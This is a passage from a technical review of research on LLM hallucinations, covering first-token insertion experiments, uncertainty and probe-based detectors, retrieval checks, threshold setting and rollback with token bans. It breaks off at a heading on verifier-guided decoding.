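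Inserting even the right token turned 4% to 8% of correct answers into wrong ones in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and 37% in the smallest model. Nearly all of these answers must have originally begun with a different token, such as the first token of another accepted name, because inserting the token that a model was about to write anyway changes nothing.

When Sok and colleagues inserted the most probable incorrect token from the model's own likely choices, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA fell from 66% to 52%. Inserting the correct token raised it to 86% on the same questions. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on each benchmark. In the "24" example, "It" helped by postponing the number, but postponing the answer doesn't seem to be enough to help with most short factual questions.

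The right token also repaired more errors when the model had already considered it likely. The table shows averages over the 16 models.

| Rank of the right first token in the model's own probabilities | Share of wrong answers | Share of these that the right token corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Above 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

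In 41% of the errors, the right token ranked below the top 50, so a search among the model's most probable alternatives will usually miss it. Other tokens can also lead to the right answer, as "It" did. Sok and colleagues tried every first token in the smallest set that held 95% of the probability. For Llama-3.1-8B, at least one of these tokens led to a correct answer in 41% of the errors.

Picking that token without knowing the answer is much harder. In another test, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write 36 candidate answers to each question, one starting with each letter and digit, and used the model's own probabilities to choose among them. Under strict scoring, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 52.2%, although 64.2% of the questions had a correct candidate. Ordinary beam search reached 53.0%. The model usually gave its original wrong start a higher probability than the right one.

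### Names that begin alike

Correcting the first token of a name may not be enough, partly because several names can share that token. Suppose the question is who designed a certain bridge, the right answer is Martin Hale, and the model begins with "Peter". If someone replaces "Peter" with "Martin" and the model then gives "Scott" a probability of 0.6 and "Hale" 0.3, greedy decoding writes "Martin Scott", which is still wrong. Fixing the answer takes a second replacement, of "Scott" with "Hale".

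Many different answers begin with the same token because a first token is often shorter than a word. In Sok and colleagues' English questions, the first token of the answer averaged three to four characters, depending on the model family, and was a single character for 20% to 31% of the questions. The problem is worse in some other languages. Russian answers often begin with a one-letter token, and supplying the right first token raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 16 percentage points on the Russian questions, compared with 24 on the English versions.

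Sok and colleagues also counted how many answers in each benchmark begin with the same token. For questions where the right token was missing from the model's own likely choices, they compared inserting it with the best result that any of those choices could give. The right token did better by 8 percentage points if it began only one answer in the benchmark, by 10 to 16 points if it began between 2 and 20, and by at most 2 points if it began 21 or more. The model can still find the right name when a few answers share its first token, but a very common first token barely narrows the options.

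Ruscio and Thompson marked the wrong answers whose first token also begins another entity's name. The mark doesn't show whether the model went on to write that other name, so we can't use it to tell how much of the gap between first token and full answer comes from names that start with the same token.

The same kind of error occurs when nobody intervenes. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong answers from nine instruction-tuned models to questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. In one type of error, the model gives a probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that fit the right answer and writes one of them, but then continues with a different name. For example, it writes "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith. According to the published counts, this type made up 12% of wrong answers for Llama-3.2-1B and 37% for Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the first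 token would not fix these answers, because that token was already right and the mistake is in a later one.

The 37% is probably too high. Yeom and colleagues marked answers by matching text and found that Llama-3.1-70B got 45% right. Sok and colleagues, an overlapping group, used a language model as the judge and found that the same model got 91% right on TriviaQA and 54% on NQ-Open. Different prompts may explain some of the gap, but text matching probably also rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, many of which would begin with the right token. The subtitle of Yeom and colleagues' paper, which says that larger models fail "despite knowing the answer", is also too strong for this type of error. "Adam" may have a high probability only because "Adam Levine" does, and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish this from knowing the correct answer.

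Sok and colleagues inserted the correct answer one token at a time until the model answered correctly or they reached the end of it. In the largest model of each family, this repaired 81% to 85% of the errors, and the first token alone repaired about 45%. A little over a third of the errors needed more than one token, though by then the inserted text may reveal the answer. The remaining 15% to 19% of errors persisted even with the complete answer inserted. This can happen when the model keeps writing past the end of the answer. For example, Llama-3.1-8B turned "Colorado" into "Colorado River" and "Cow" into "Cowpox".

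### Whether errors are easier to enter than to leave

A model that has started on a false answer may also be hard to correct. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, argues that false answers act like a basin that a model falls into easily and escapes with difficulty. Akarlar tested one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 61 prompts, sampling 20 continuations of each at a temperature of 0.7. Of these prompts, 27 produced at least two correct and at least two false continuations. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, for instance, the model correctly answered Naypyidaw three times and incorrectly answered Yangon 17 times.

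In these cases the model's probabilities are identical before the first token and differ sharply right after it. This is expected because a run that begins with "Naypyidaw" and one that begins with "Yangon" have different prefixes from then on. The divergence therefore isn't evidence of a special mechanism behind false answers.

In the main experiment, Akarlar swapped activations rather than tokens, copying the activations at one layer between a correct and a false run of the same prompt. This turned correct answers false in up to 87.5% of trials and false answers correct in up to 33.3%. Each figure is the highest rate among 28 layers and is based on 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%.

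The difference between the two directions may have a simpler explanation. When Akarlar resampled these prompts without any intervention, only 10.4% of the answers were correct. The rest were false or impossible to classify, so any disturbance that made a correct run start over would often produce one of these answers. Ruling this out would require a control that measures how often correct runs turn false after a neutral disturbance, and Akarlar has none for that direction.

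The evidence that false runs can be corrected at all is also weak. The paper reports four different correction rates for the same layer and step (33.3%, 29.2%, 20.8% and 12.5%), perhaps from separate runs. The highest differs significantly from the 10.4% baseline, but the lowest is the same as the rate Akarlar got by copying activations from an unrelated prompt.

Even if the 33.3% figure were reliable, it would not predict how well token replacement works. Akarlar changed the activations at the step after the first token, which apparently left the wrong token in the text for the model to build on, whereas token replacement removes it. For Myanmar's capital, substituting the first token of "Naypyidaw" would very likely have been enough to correct the answer, since the model had produced "Naypyidaw" three times by itself.

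### When the model lacks the fact

If a model never learned a fact, the right first token can still help it guess. In Sok and colleagues' example, a person told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could say Paris without knowing the answer. Some of the answers that the inserted token corrected must be guesses of this kind, and so must some of those that Ruscio and Thompson's edit corrected.

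To test how much four models were guessing, Sok and colleagues gave them two beginnings of an answer to each question. One was right, and the other began a wrong answer of the same type that the model rated about equally likely. If the models were only guessing, they would have been more confident after the right beginning for about 50% of the questions. The actual figure was 60% to 67%. The models can therefore recognise some right beginnings that they wouldn't have produced, but the difference from chance is modest.

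As a second check, Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B reason step by step, without hints, 16 times about each question it had got wrong. At least one attempt was correct for 59% of these questions. The inserted token corrected 60% of the errors on those questions and 27% of the errors on questions that no attempt had solved. The corrections in the second group are the most likely to be guesses, although 16 attempts can also miss a fact that the model has stored.

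Ruscio and Thompson trained a probe to find the missing answer in the activations of the model's middle layers. The probe had to pick the first token of the right answer over those of up to eight wrong answers to the same type of question. It succeeded for 27% to 31% of the failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a probe trained on random labels. The failures where it succeeded were no easier to repair than the others, so finding traces of the right answer doesn't show that an intervention will work.

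They also found questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt layout and wrongly with another, so the model clearly had the fact. There were only 18 to 45 such questions per model. Copying activations from the successful layout into the failing one restored the right first token for 56% to 89% of these questions, compared with at most 12% when the activations came from a different question.

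A model's size strongly affects how many of its errors come from facts it lacks. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually reproduce it when shown the original text leading up to it. By this measure, Gemma 3 lacked 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lacked 2% to 5%.

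Without step-by-step thinking, the strongest models failed on roughly 26% to 34% of the facts, even though they had stored nearly all of them. The test was strict because a model had to answer four questions about each fact, including two in reverse. Thinking let the reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored.

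Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that token replacement could correct a larger share of errors in strong models, because more of those errors concern facts the models have stored. But in Sok and colleagues' experiment, the repair rate did not rise with model size beyond the smallest models, and neither that experiment nor Ruscio and Thompson's included a frontier model.

Some prompts have no right answer to restore. Akarlar's set included 22 prompts about things that don't exist, such as the Treaty of Borgovia, and for nine of them all 20 samples were false. Replacing a token in an answer to such a prompt could at best lead the model to question the premise.

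## Detecting a suspect token while the answer is being written

Rollouts are too slow for live use, so a live detector has to evaluate each token using what is available at that moment. Some detectors use the probabilities the model has just computed, which takes the least extra computation. Others use the model's activations, pass the text to a second model or compare it with retrieved documents.

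### Uncertainty in the model's probabilities

Entropy, negative log-likelihood and the top-two margin are three measures of uncertainty that can be calculated from the next-token probabilities alone. Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable the chosen token was. The top-two margin is the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens, so a small margin indicates uncertainty. The table shows all three measures for the false token "Three" in the Mars example, with the original probabilities (0.60, 0.30 and 0.10) and the confident ones (0.98, 0.01 and 0.01).

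| Measure | Formula | Spread-out case | Confident case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | $-\log_2 p(\text{chosen token})$ | 0.74 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Entropy | $-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$ | 1.30 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Top-two margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.30 | 0.97 |

A detector would flag a token when either of the first two values is high or the margin is low. All three give some reason for suspicion in the spread-out case, and none does in the confident case.

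No threshold can fix this. If the model had given 0.98 to the true token "Two" instead of "Three", all three values would be the same. A threshold that flagged "Three" would therefore also flag every true token that the model writes with the same confidence.

The measures can also flag the wrong token. If the model samples "Two" in the spread-out case, its negative log-likelihood is 3.32 bits, more than four times that of "Three". Some of the uncertainty is also only about wording, since "Two" and "It" both lead to the true answer. Semantic entropy removes the wording problem by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same and measuring how the probability spreads over the groups. But it needs several finished answers, so it takes a lot of compute to use during generation, and it still misses an error that appears in every sample.

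*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents cases where models gave false answers with high certainty despite having learned the right ones, and found that existing mitigation methods did little about them. *HACK* (2025) separates these cases from errors where the model is certain only because it never learned the correct information. Uncertainty measures therefore miss some of the errors that replacing a token could correct.

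### Probes that read the activations

A probe may detect an error that the probabilities don't reveal, because the model's activations contain more information than its final choice of token. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and other entities in long answers. Every token in an entity can be labeled because the entity has clear boundaries in the text, whereas a whole claim often has no such boundaries and may not be checkable until the sentence ends.

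To produce the labels, Obeso and colleagues had several models answer thousands of prompts that asked for many specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and marked it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated. A human annotator agreed with the labels in 84% of 50 cases. In another check, the procedure caught 80.6% of 904 planted errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. The labels used to train and test the probes therefore contained a fair number of mistakes.

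The simplest version of the probe is linear:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Here $h_i$ holds the activations at token $i$, taken from a layer about 95% of the way through the network. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1.

Often only part of a labelled entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the false part may be just the last token, "02". Training that demanded a high score everywhere would teach the probe to flag "born" as well. Obeso and colleagues therefore start with labels for each token and gradually shift the training towards the highest score in the entity:

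$$\text{score(entity)} = \max_{i \in \text{entity}} p_i$$

An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, so it counts as true only if all its tokens score low. For example, if the tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.05, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.85, the entity scores 0.85.

Researchers usually summarize a detector's accuracy with AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows Obeso and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, in that order. LongFact and HealthBench both call for long answers, and HealthBench covers medical subjects. Perplexity here ranks single tokens in the same order as negative log-likelihood. The detector in the last row also uses adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights inside the model.

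| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

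The probes' advantage is largest in long answers. On short TriviaQA questions, plain entropy did slightly better than the linear probe for the smaller Llama, so a probe is not always worth training. Entropy did worse on those questions for the larger Llama. This would be expected if more of the larger model's errors were confident, but two models are too few to show a trend. The comparison doesn't separate confident errors from hesitant ones, so it doesn't show how many errors like "24" a probe would catch.

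Two details of the scoring make the probes look more useful for token replacement than they are. On the factual benchmarks, the AUROC measures only how well the probes separate false entities from true ones, so it doesn't count false alarms that a live detector could raise on the ordinary words in between. On MATH, the probe only had to separate wrong solutions from right ones by their highest-scoring token, so it could succeed without identifying the token that caused the error.

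The probes also miss false relations between real things, such as a real book credited to the wrong real author. The labelling procedure sometimes marked a longer phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues did not design the method for them.

A probe's performance also depends on whether it was trained on long or short answers. Probes trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below short-answer probes when tested on short answers. The gap was about 0.10 when short-answer probes were tested on long answers. Labels for trivia questions are much easier to produce, but they are a poor substitute when the detector has to monitor long answers.

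### Cost and timing

A probe adds almost nothing to the running time. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) measured 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds for its probes, compared with 4.3 seconds to generate the text. Adding the adapters is less simple because they can change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues penalised such changes during training, which kept the 8B model's output distribution nearly the same, and still reached an AUROC of 0.89 on LongFact.

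The probe can flag a token one step after the model chooses it at the earliest, because the activations at that token exist only once the model has begun to process it. This delay matters little, since deleting one token takes little compute. The delay can be longer because the probe learns to give its high score to the most telling token in an entity, which may come after the error began. For example, a false year may begin with "20" but get the high score at "02", or a false first name may be detected only at the surname. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) therefore relies on attribution signals from earlier layers, which are available before the model chooses a token.

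Obeso and colleagues tested stopping generation when the probe flagged a token and answering "I don't know" instead, using SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping at high-scoring tokens made the remaining answers more accurate, but a meaningful reduction in errors also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

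### Probes on other models and with more layers

A probe can run on a different model from the one writing the answer. When Obeso and colleagues fed one model's text through another model with its own probe, AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. Probes on larger models did better, and text from smaller models was easier to judge. The signal therefore seems to reflect whether the text fits what the observing model has learned, more than information specific to the writing model about its own errors. This makes detection possible even when the writing model's activations are inaccessible, but it requires running a second model over the text.

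Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network that can learn curved boundaries. Their AUROC and accuracy figures are identical in every probe row, which suggests a reporting error, so recall, the share of errors a detector catches, is the safer guide. With the threshold set to flag 10% of correct items, recall rose from 69% to 70% on LongFact and from 74% to 77% on HealthBench.

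The gain on TriviaQA was far larger, from 17% to 69%, but Obeso and colleagues' linear probes reached 76% and 86% on that benchmark. Liang and Wang's linear probe may therefore have done poorly more because of how they trained it than because of a general weakness in linear probes. Accuracy is also a poor measure when errors are rare. On an extended version of LongFact, their neural probe was 94% accurate but caught only 8% of the errors at its default threshold.

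### Finding where an error begins

Replacing a token requires knowing where the false passage starts, which is harder than knowing that it is false. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) aimed to detect this starting point, and labelled each token as correct, the first token of an error, or a continuation of one. First tokens of errors made up 2.4% of the text from SmolLM2 and 2.2% from TinyLlama, both small models, but only 0.48% from Mistral-7B, which answered from supplied documents.

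On SmolLM2's text, a probe that judged each token by its own activations reached an AUROC of 0.90 for first tokens. At its working threshold, however, it caught only 39% of them, and its precision was only 32%, so about two of every three flags would interrupt correct text. Its average precision over all thresholds was 0.33, far better than the 0.024 expected from random flags.

More complex detectors raised precision to as much as 0.54 on the same text, but recall fell to 23%. The versions Gupta and Buscaldi tested also read the tokens after the suspect one, so they can't run during generation. The choice of layers made little difference. One random set of layers did at least as well as the selected set, except for a slightly lower AUROC with the simple probe.

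A stronger observer helped more. When Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, read SmolLM2's text, the simple probe's recall rose to 57% and its precision to 42%. Gupta and Buscaldi also report that an observer smaller than the writer can work better, but only with detectors that read ahead. Those detectors found Mistral's errors better from SmolLM2's activations than from Mistral's own, though this result is based on 57 first tokens and a single training run. The simple probe, which could run live, did better on Mistral's own activations.

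Two methods for longer passages can detect that an error has occurred, but they don't identify the first wrong token. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores each reasoning step instead of each token, and found that pooling the activations of everything written so far obscures the signal from the newest step. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gets a clearer signal by reading the activations at the end of the first sentence, since a model has often given its answer by then.

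### A separate detector, and what its hints are worth

A second model can also learn to mark errors directly from the text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) built the detector TokenHD for mathematics. They collected solutions from GPT-4o-mini and asked four other models to copy out the wrong passages. They matched these passages to tokens and averaged the four sets of labels, giving more weight to the models whose labels best matched a reference set. The strongest of the four, o4-mini, received about 60% of the weight. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on about 49,000 labelled solutions.

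Min and colleagues measure accuracy by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. On wrong solutions from four mathematics benchmarks, the 8B detector scored 64 to 69 out of 100, compared with 46 to 49 for the same model before training. Its AUROC was 0.87 to 0.90. In correct solutions, it wrongly flagged 1.3% to 4.2% of tokens, depending on the benchmark, or roughly 6 to 21 tokens in a 500-token solution. GPT-5 and o3 produced the reference labels, which human raters scored 4.63 out of 5.

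The detector's performance depends on its training data. Its F1 on MATH problems fell from 65 to 41 when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the solutions, and it scored 41 to 49 on code before Min and colleagues added code to the training data. They excluded factual errors, arguing that retrieval largely deals with them, so TokenHD is weak evidence about detecting errors of recall. They also ran the detector only on finished solutions, but Qwen3 models process text from left to right, so a similar detector could in principle score tokens as they are generated.

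Min and colleagues also tested whether marking the error helps a model correct it. They showed GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions to MATH problems and asked it to write complete new ones, with up to three attempts. The hints ranged from only saying that the solution was wrong to marking the true errors.

| Hint | Correct on first attempt | Correct within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong", with no location | 8.5% | 16.9% |
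| Suspect paragraphs | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Suspect tokens from TokenHD | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| True errors | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Even with the true errors marked, four in five solutions stayed wrong after three attempts, so locating the error was not the main obstacle. Min and colleagues say that TokenHD reached 98% of the upper bound, but most of that comes from the 16.9% of solutions that were corrected without marking any error. Marking the true errors added 3.4 points and marking the errors TokenHD detected added 3.0, so a perfect detector would have improved the result by only 0.4 points.

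These differences are also very small. The published percentages are all consistent with a test set of 236 solutions. If that was its size, TokenHD's hints led to seven more repaired solutions than no hints, which could be chance, and hints marking the true errors led to one more than TokenHD's.

The gap is wider on the first attempt, which is also closer to live use because the second and third attempts require someone who already knows that the new answer is wrong. Marking the true errors repaired 14.4% of the solutions on the first attempt, against 11.4% with TokenHD. Better detection might therefore still help a system that gets only one attempt, although about 86% of the solutions stayed wrong even with the true errors marked.

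GPT-4o-mini could often solve these problems. When Min and colleagues drew ten new solutions for each, at least one was correct for 56.4% of the problems, and a majority vote was correct for 25.8%. The repair rates may have been lower partly because the wrong solution stayed in the prompt and led the model back to the same mistake. Replacing a token deletes the error and everything after it, so these repair rates do not predict how often replacement would succeed.

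### Checking against retrieved text

An uncertainty measure won't flag a false date to which the model assigns high probability, but someone with the right document can spot the error. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) combines uncertainty measurement with evidence checks. After the model writes a sentence, the method identifies the important concepts, uses the model's probabilities to select the doubtful ones and searches for evidence about them. If the evidence contradicts the sentence, the model rewrites it before continuing, so that later sentences don't build on the error. Checking only the doubtful concepts reduces the number of searches, but it leaves confident errors unchecked.

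Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, check every sentence against documents that the model already has in its prompt. Their monitor, SynCheck, combines four signals:

- the probabilities of the sentence's tokens
- the model's uncertainty, measured from entropy and from its activations
- how much the next-token probabilities change when the documents are removed from the prompt
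- the verdict of a small model that judges whether the documents support the sentence

The third signal identifies sentences that the model would have written without using the documents. A small trained classifier combines all four signals into one score.

Across six sets of tasks, SynCheck's average AUROC was 0.83 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.87 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Most of this performance came from the comparison with the documents. A support-checking model alone reached 0.80 and 0.84, while the lowest token probability in the sentence reached only 0.62 for both models.

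When a sentence scores too low, Wu and colleagues delete it and sample several replacements, keeping those with the best scores. This raised the share of supported statements from 61% to 70% for Llama and from 62% to 67% for Mistral. Answers also became shorter, from 9.8 to 6.3 statements for Llama, so the average number of supported statements probably fell too. Ending the answer before the first suspect sentence gave 68% for Llama and 69% for Mistral. Much of the improvement therefore came from leaving statements out, although the full method still beat ordinary decoding when Wu and colleagues cut both to the same number of sentences.

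A document can support a false answer. In one of the six sets, Wu and colleagues asked for biographies of famous people but supplied evidence about someone else with the names swapped. An answer that repeated those errors would count as faithful. This kind of checker can therefore correct factual errors only if the retrieved text is correct and relevant.

More recent systems check individual claims. *CheckRLM* (2026) extracts factual claims from a model's reasoning, retrieves documents and corrects the reasoning where it conflicts with them. If the documents contain nothing relevant, it leaves the reasoning unchanged. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) checks claims after the answer is complete. It retrieves five guideline passages for each claim and rewrites the refuted claims in up to three rounds.

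Finding errors was also easier than fixing them in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). An automatic checker marked 3,014 of 7,926 claims for repair. A model proposed rewrites for 1,686 of them, and only 913 rewrites, covering 30% of the marked claims, passed a final check.

Checking a claim during generation is easier when a program can determine whether it is correct. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) extracts each mathematical claim as soon as it is complete and tests it while the model keeps writing. If the two sides of an equation differ, the system interrupts the model, discards the text after the faulty step and adds a sentence pointing out the mismatch. Unlike token replacement, this method keeps the faulty step in the prefix. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) applies a similar idea to computer code, using tests to determine whether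 the text so far is wrong and uncertainty to help locate the error. For factual claims, checking against a document could replace the tests.

### Setting a threshold when errors are rare

Every detector described here produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the system intervenes. Let $b$ be the base rate, meaning the share of tokens that begin an error. Let $R$ be recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, the share of other tokens that the detector wrongly flags. The precision is then:

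$$P = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

When $b$ is small, even a low $F$ produces many false alarms because so many tokens are correct. The table shows this for 10,000 tokens, 200 of which begin an error, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.90. The calculation assumes that the scores of errors and of other tokens follow two bell curves of equal width. The last column uses only 50 errors, which is close to the rate in Mistral's text.

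| False-positive rate | Recall | Errors caught, of 200 | False alarms | Precision | Precision with 50 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 140 | 980 | 13% | 3% |
| 2% | 40% | 81 | 196 | 29% | 9% |
| 1% | 30% | 61 | 98 | 38% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 20 | 10 | 67% | 34% |

The assumed curves match the measurements fairly well. Obeso and colleagues' best probes caught about 70% of false entities in long answers with a false-positive rate of 10%. Gupta and Buscaldi's simple probe caught 39% of first tokens with a false-positive rate of about 2%. In a 300-token answer, a 10% rate produces about 29 false alarms, while a 0.1% rate produces about one false alarm every three answers.

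The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose that intervening repairs a real error with probability $g$ and spoils correct text with probability $h$. If a repair is worth as much as a spoiled answer costs, intervening pays when the probability $p$ that the token is wrong satisfies:

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,h, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

Sok and colleagues' experiments are a favourable case because the researchers knew the correct first token. Inserting it repaired about 45% of wrong answers and spoiled about 6% of right ones in the larger models, so a detector's precision would have to exceed 12% for replacement to repair more answers than it spoils. If a replacement chosen without that knowledge repaired only 10% of errors and spoiled 10% of correct passages, the threshold would be 50%. In the table, only the strictest setting has a precision above 50%, and it misses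 nine errors in ten.

A detector's raw score usually differs from the probability $p$. Gupta and Buscaldi, for example, gave the first tokens of errors at least 20 times the normal weight in training, because otherwise the detector could do well by ignoring them. With a weight of 20, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of only about 5%, if one ignores the tokens that continue an error. The threshold therefore has to be set on separate labelled text in which errors are as rare as in real use. It also has to be set again when the model or the subject changes, since both alter the base rate.

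Using two detectors in sequence eases the trade-off. A fast probe can flag many tokens, and a slower search can then check only those. At the 10% setting in the table, the probe flags 1,120 of the 10,000 tokens. Suppose the search is as accurate as Obeso and colleagues' labelling procedure, which caught 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unaltered entities, and that its mistakes are independent of the probe's. Together they would catch about 113 errors and raise 155 false alarms, a precision of 42%. The probe alone reaches a similar precision at the 1% setting but catches only 61 errors.

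## Deciding where to cut and how to keep the error from returning

Once a detector has flagged a token, the system has to undo the error and stop the model from making it again. A rollback has four steps:

1. Cut the text back to a point before the error.
2. Restore the model's stored state for the remaining prefix.
3. Forbid the failed token, or make it less likely.
4. Resume generation.

The stored state is the key-value (KV) cache. When a transformer processes a token, each layer computes two sets of numbers for it, a key and a value, which later tokens use to draw information from it. The software keeps these in memory to avoid recomputing them at every step. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so deleting the entries for the cut tokens restores exactly the state the model had before it wrote them. The system also needs the model's next-token probabilities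 at the cut, which it can save during generation or recompute by processing the last remaining token again.

Without the third step, the model could pick the failed token again, with its old probability $\pi$. A ban removes the token from the choice, and every other token's probability grows in proportion:

$$p'(w) = \frac{p(w)}{1-\pi}$$

In the Mars example, banning "Three" raises "It" from 0.30 to 0.75 and "Two" from 0.10 to 0.25. In the confident case, where "Three" had a probability of 0.98, the ban raises "It" and "Two" from 0.01 to 0.50 each. A real model would spread the remaining 2% over thousands of tokens, many of them unsuitable, so a ban removes a confident error but does little to select a good replacement.

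Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, use a softer penalty to stop models from overusing stock phrases. When a listed phrase appears, their sampler returns to its first token and lowers that token's probability:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

The strength $s$ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 effectively bans a phrase. Lower settings let a phrase through if the model gives it a high probability, so a model can still write "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries. This leniency is a weakness when correcting factual errors, because a model can also give a false token a high probability. At $s = 0.1$, "Three" would return 13% of the time in the spread-out case and 83% in the confident one.

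### Where to cut

The flagged token is often the wrong place to cut. Suppose the right name is Martin Hale, but the model writes "Peter Scott" and the detector flags only "Scott". If the system deletes just that token, the model has to complete a name that begins with "Peter", so the answer will still be wrong.

Cutting before the whole name solves this, but banning its first token can rule out too much. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" and "atonic". A general ban on "cat" would also block every other word that starts with that token. When they banned tokens this way for 8,000 patterns, GPT-5's rating of Gemma 3 12B's writing quality fell to 28 out of 100. Their sampler goes back only after a whole pattern has appeared, and it suppressed the patterns completely without lowering quality.

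The same problem affects names. If a model writes "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith, banning "Adam" rules out the right answer at that point. Banning the sequence is safer here because it allows "Adam" but blocks "Levine" after it. In the "Peter Scott" case, however, a sequence ban would let the model write "Peter" again with another surname. When it's unclear which part of the name is wrong, a system could try the sequence ban first, then ban the first token if the detector flags the new name too. It should match bans against the text rather than the tokens, since a model can often spell the same word with different tokens.

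Even the start of the name may be too late to cut, just as critical tokens in mathematics often come before the visible error. In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that when a model describes an image, its attention becomes more diffuse before a false noun than before a true one, and that the difference grows as the noun approaches. A detector that used only the preceding tokens reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on two models. Some of this may reflect the nouns' position in the text, because Hu and colleagues discarded every true noun after the first false one in a description, so the false nouns came later than the true ones.

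The detector also triggers at about 70% of steps, so it can't pick out one place to cut. Hu and colleagues use it to switch on contrastive decoding instead of rolling back. Contrastive decoding reweights the probabilities. The timing seemed to matter. In a test on 100 images, 12.3% of the objects mentioned were false with the detector, compared with 14.6% when contrastive decoding ran at a random 70% of steps.

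Cutting earlier removes more of the possible causes of the error but also discards more correct text. A reasonable compromise is to remove a little text first and go further back only if the error returns.

### How an error gets round a ban

A model can repeat a false claim in different words. If it can't write "Yangon" as the capital of Myanmar, it may write "Rangoon", the city's former name. Paech and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models evaded bans through small spelling changes and related word forms. The list of banned words therefore has to include synonyms, other names, and numbers written as both digits and words. Such a list is fairly easy to make for common objects in photographs, but much harder for every person, place and date that an answer might mention.

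The error can also return a few tokens later. After "It" replaces "Three", the model still has a 15% chance of continuing with "has three moons". Banning a token at one position doesn't prevent this, but banning "Yangon" for the rest of the answer would block true statements, such as that Yangon is Myanmar's largest city. The detector therefore has to check the new text too.

Retrying until the detector finds no error is risky. Suppose every attempt is false because the model hasn't learned the fact, and the detector misses 20% of false answers. If the system allows ten attempts and the detector's mistakes are independent, a false answer gets through $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, of the time. A system needs a low limit on retries and a fallback when it reaches that limit, such as leaving out the claim.

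Rollback can also delay the text the user sees. Chat interfaces usually show text as the model generates it, so a user may read a false name before the system deletes it. To prevent this, the system has to hold back any text it might still delete. If it can go back to the start of a 25-token sentence and generates 50 tokens per second, the delay is about half a second. If it can go back to any earlier point, it can't show anything until the answer is complete.

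### Verifier-Guided Decoding

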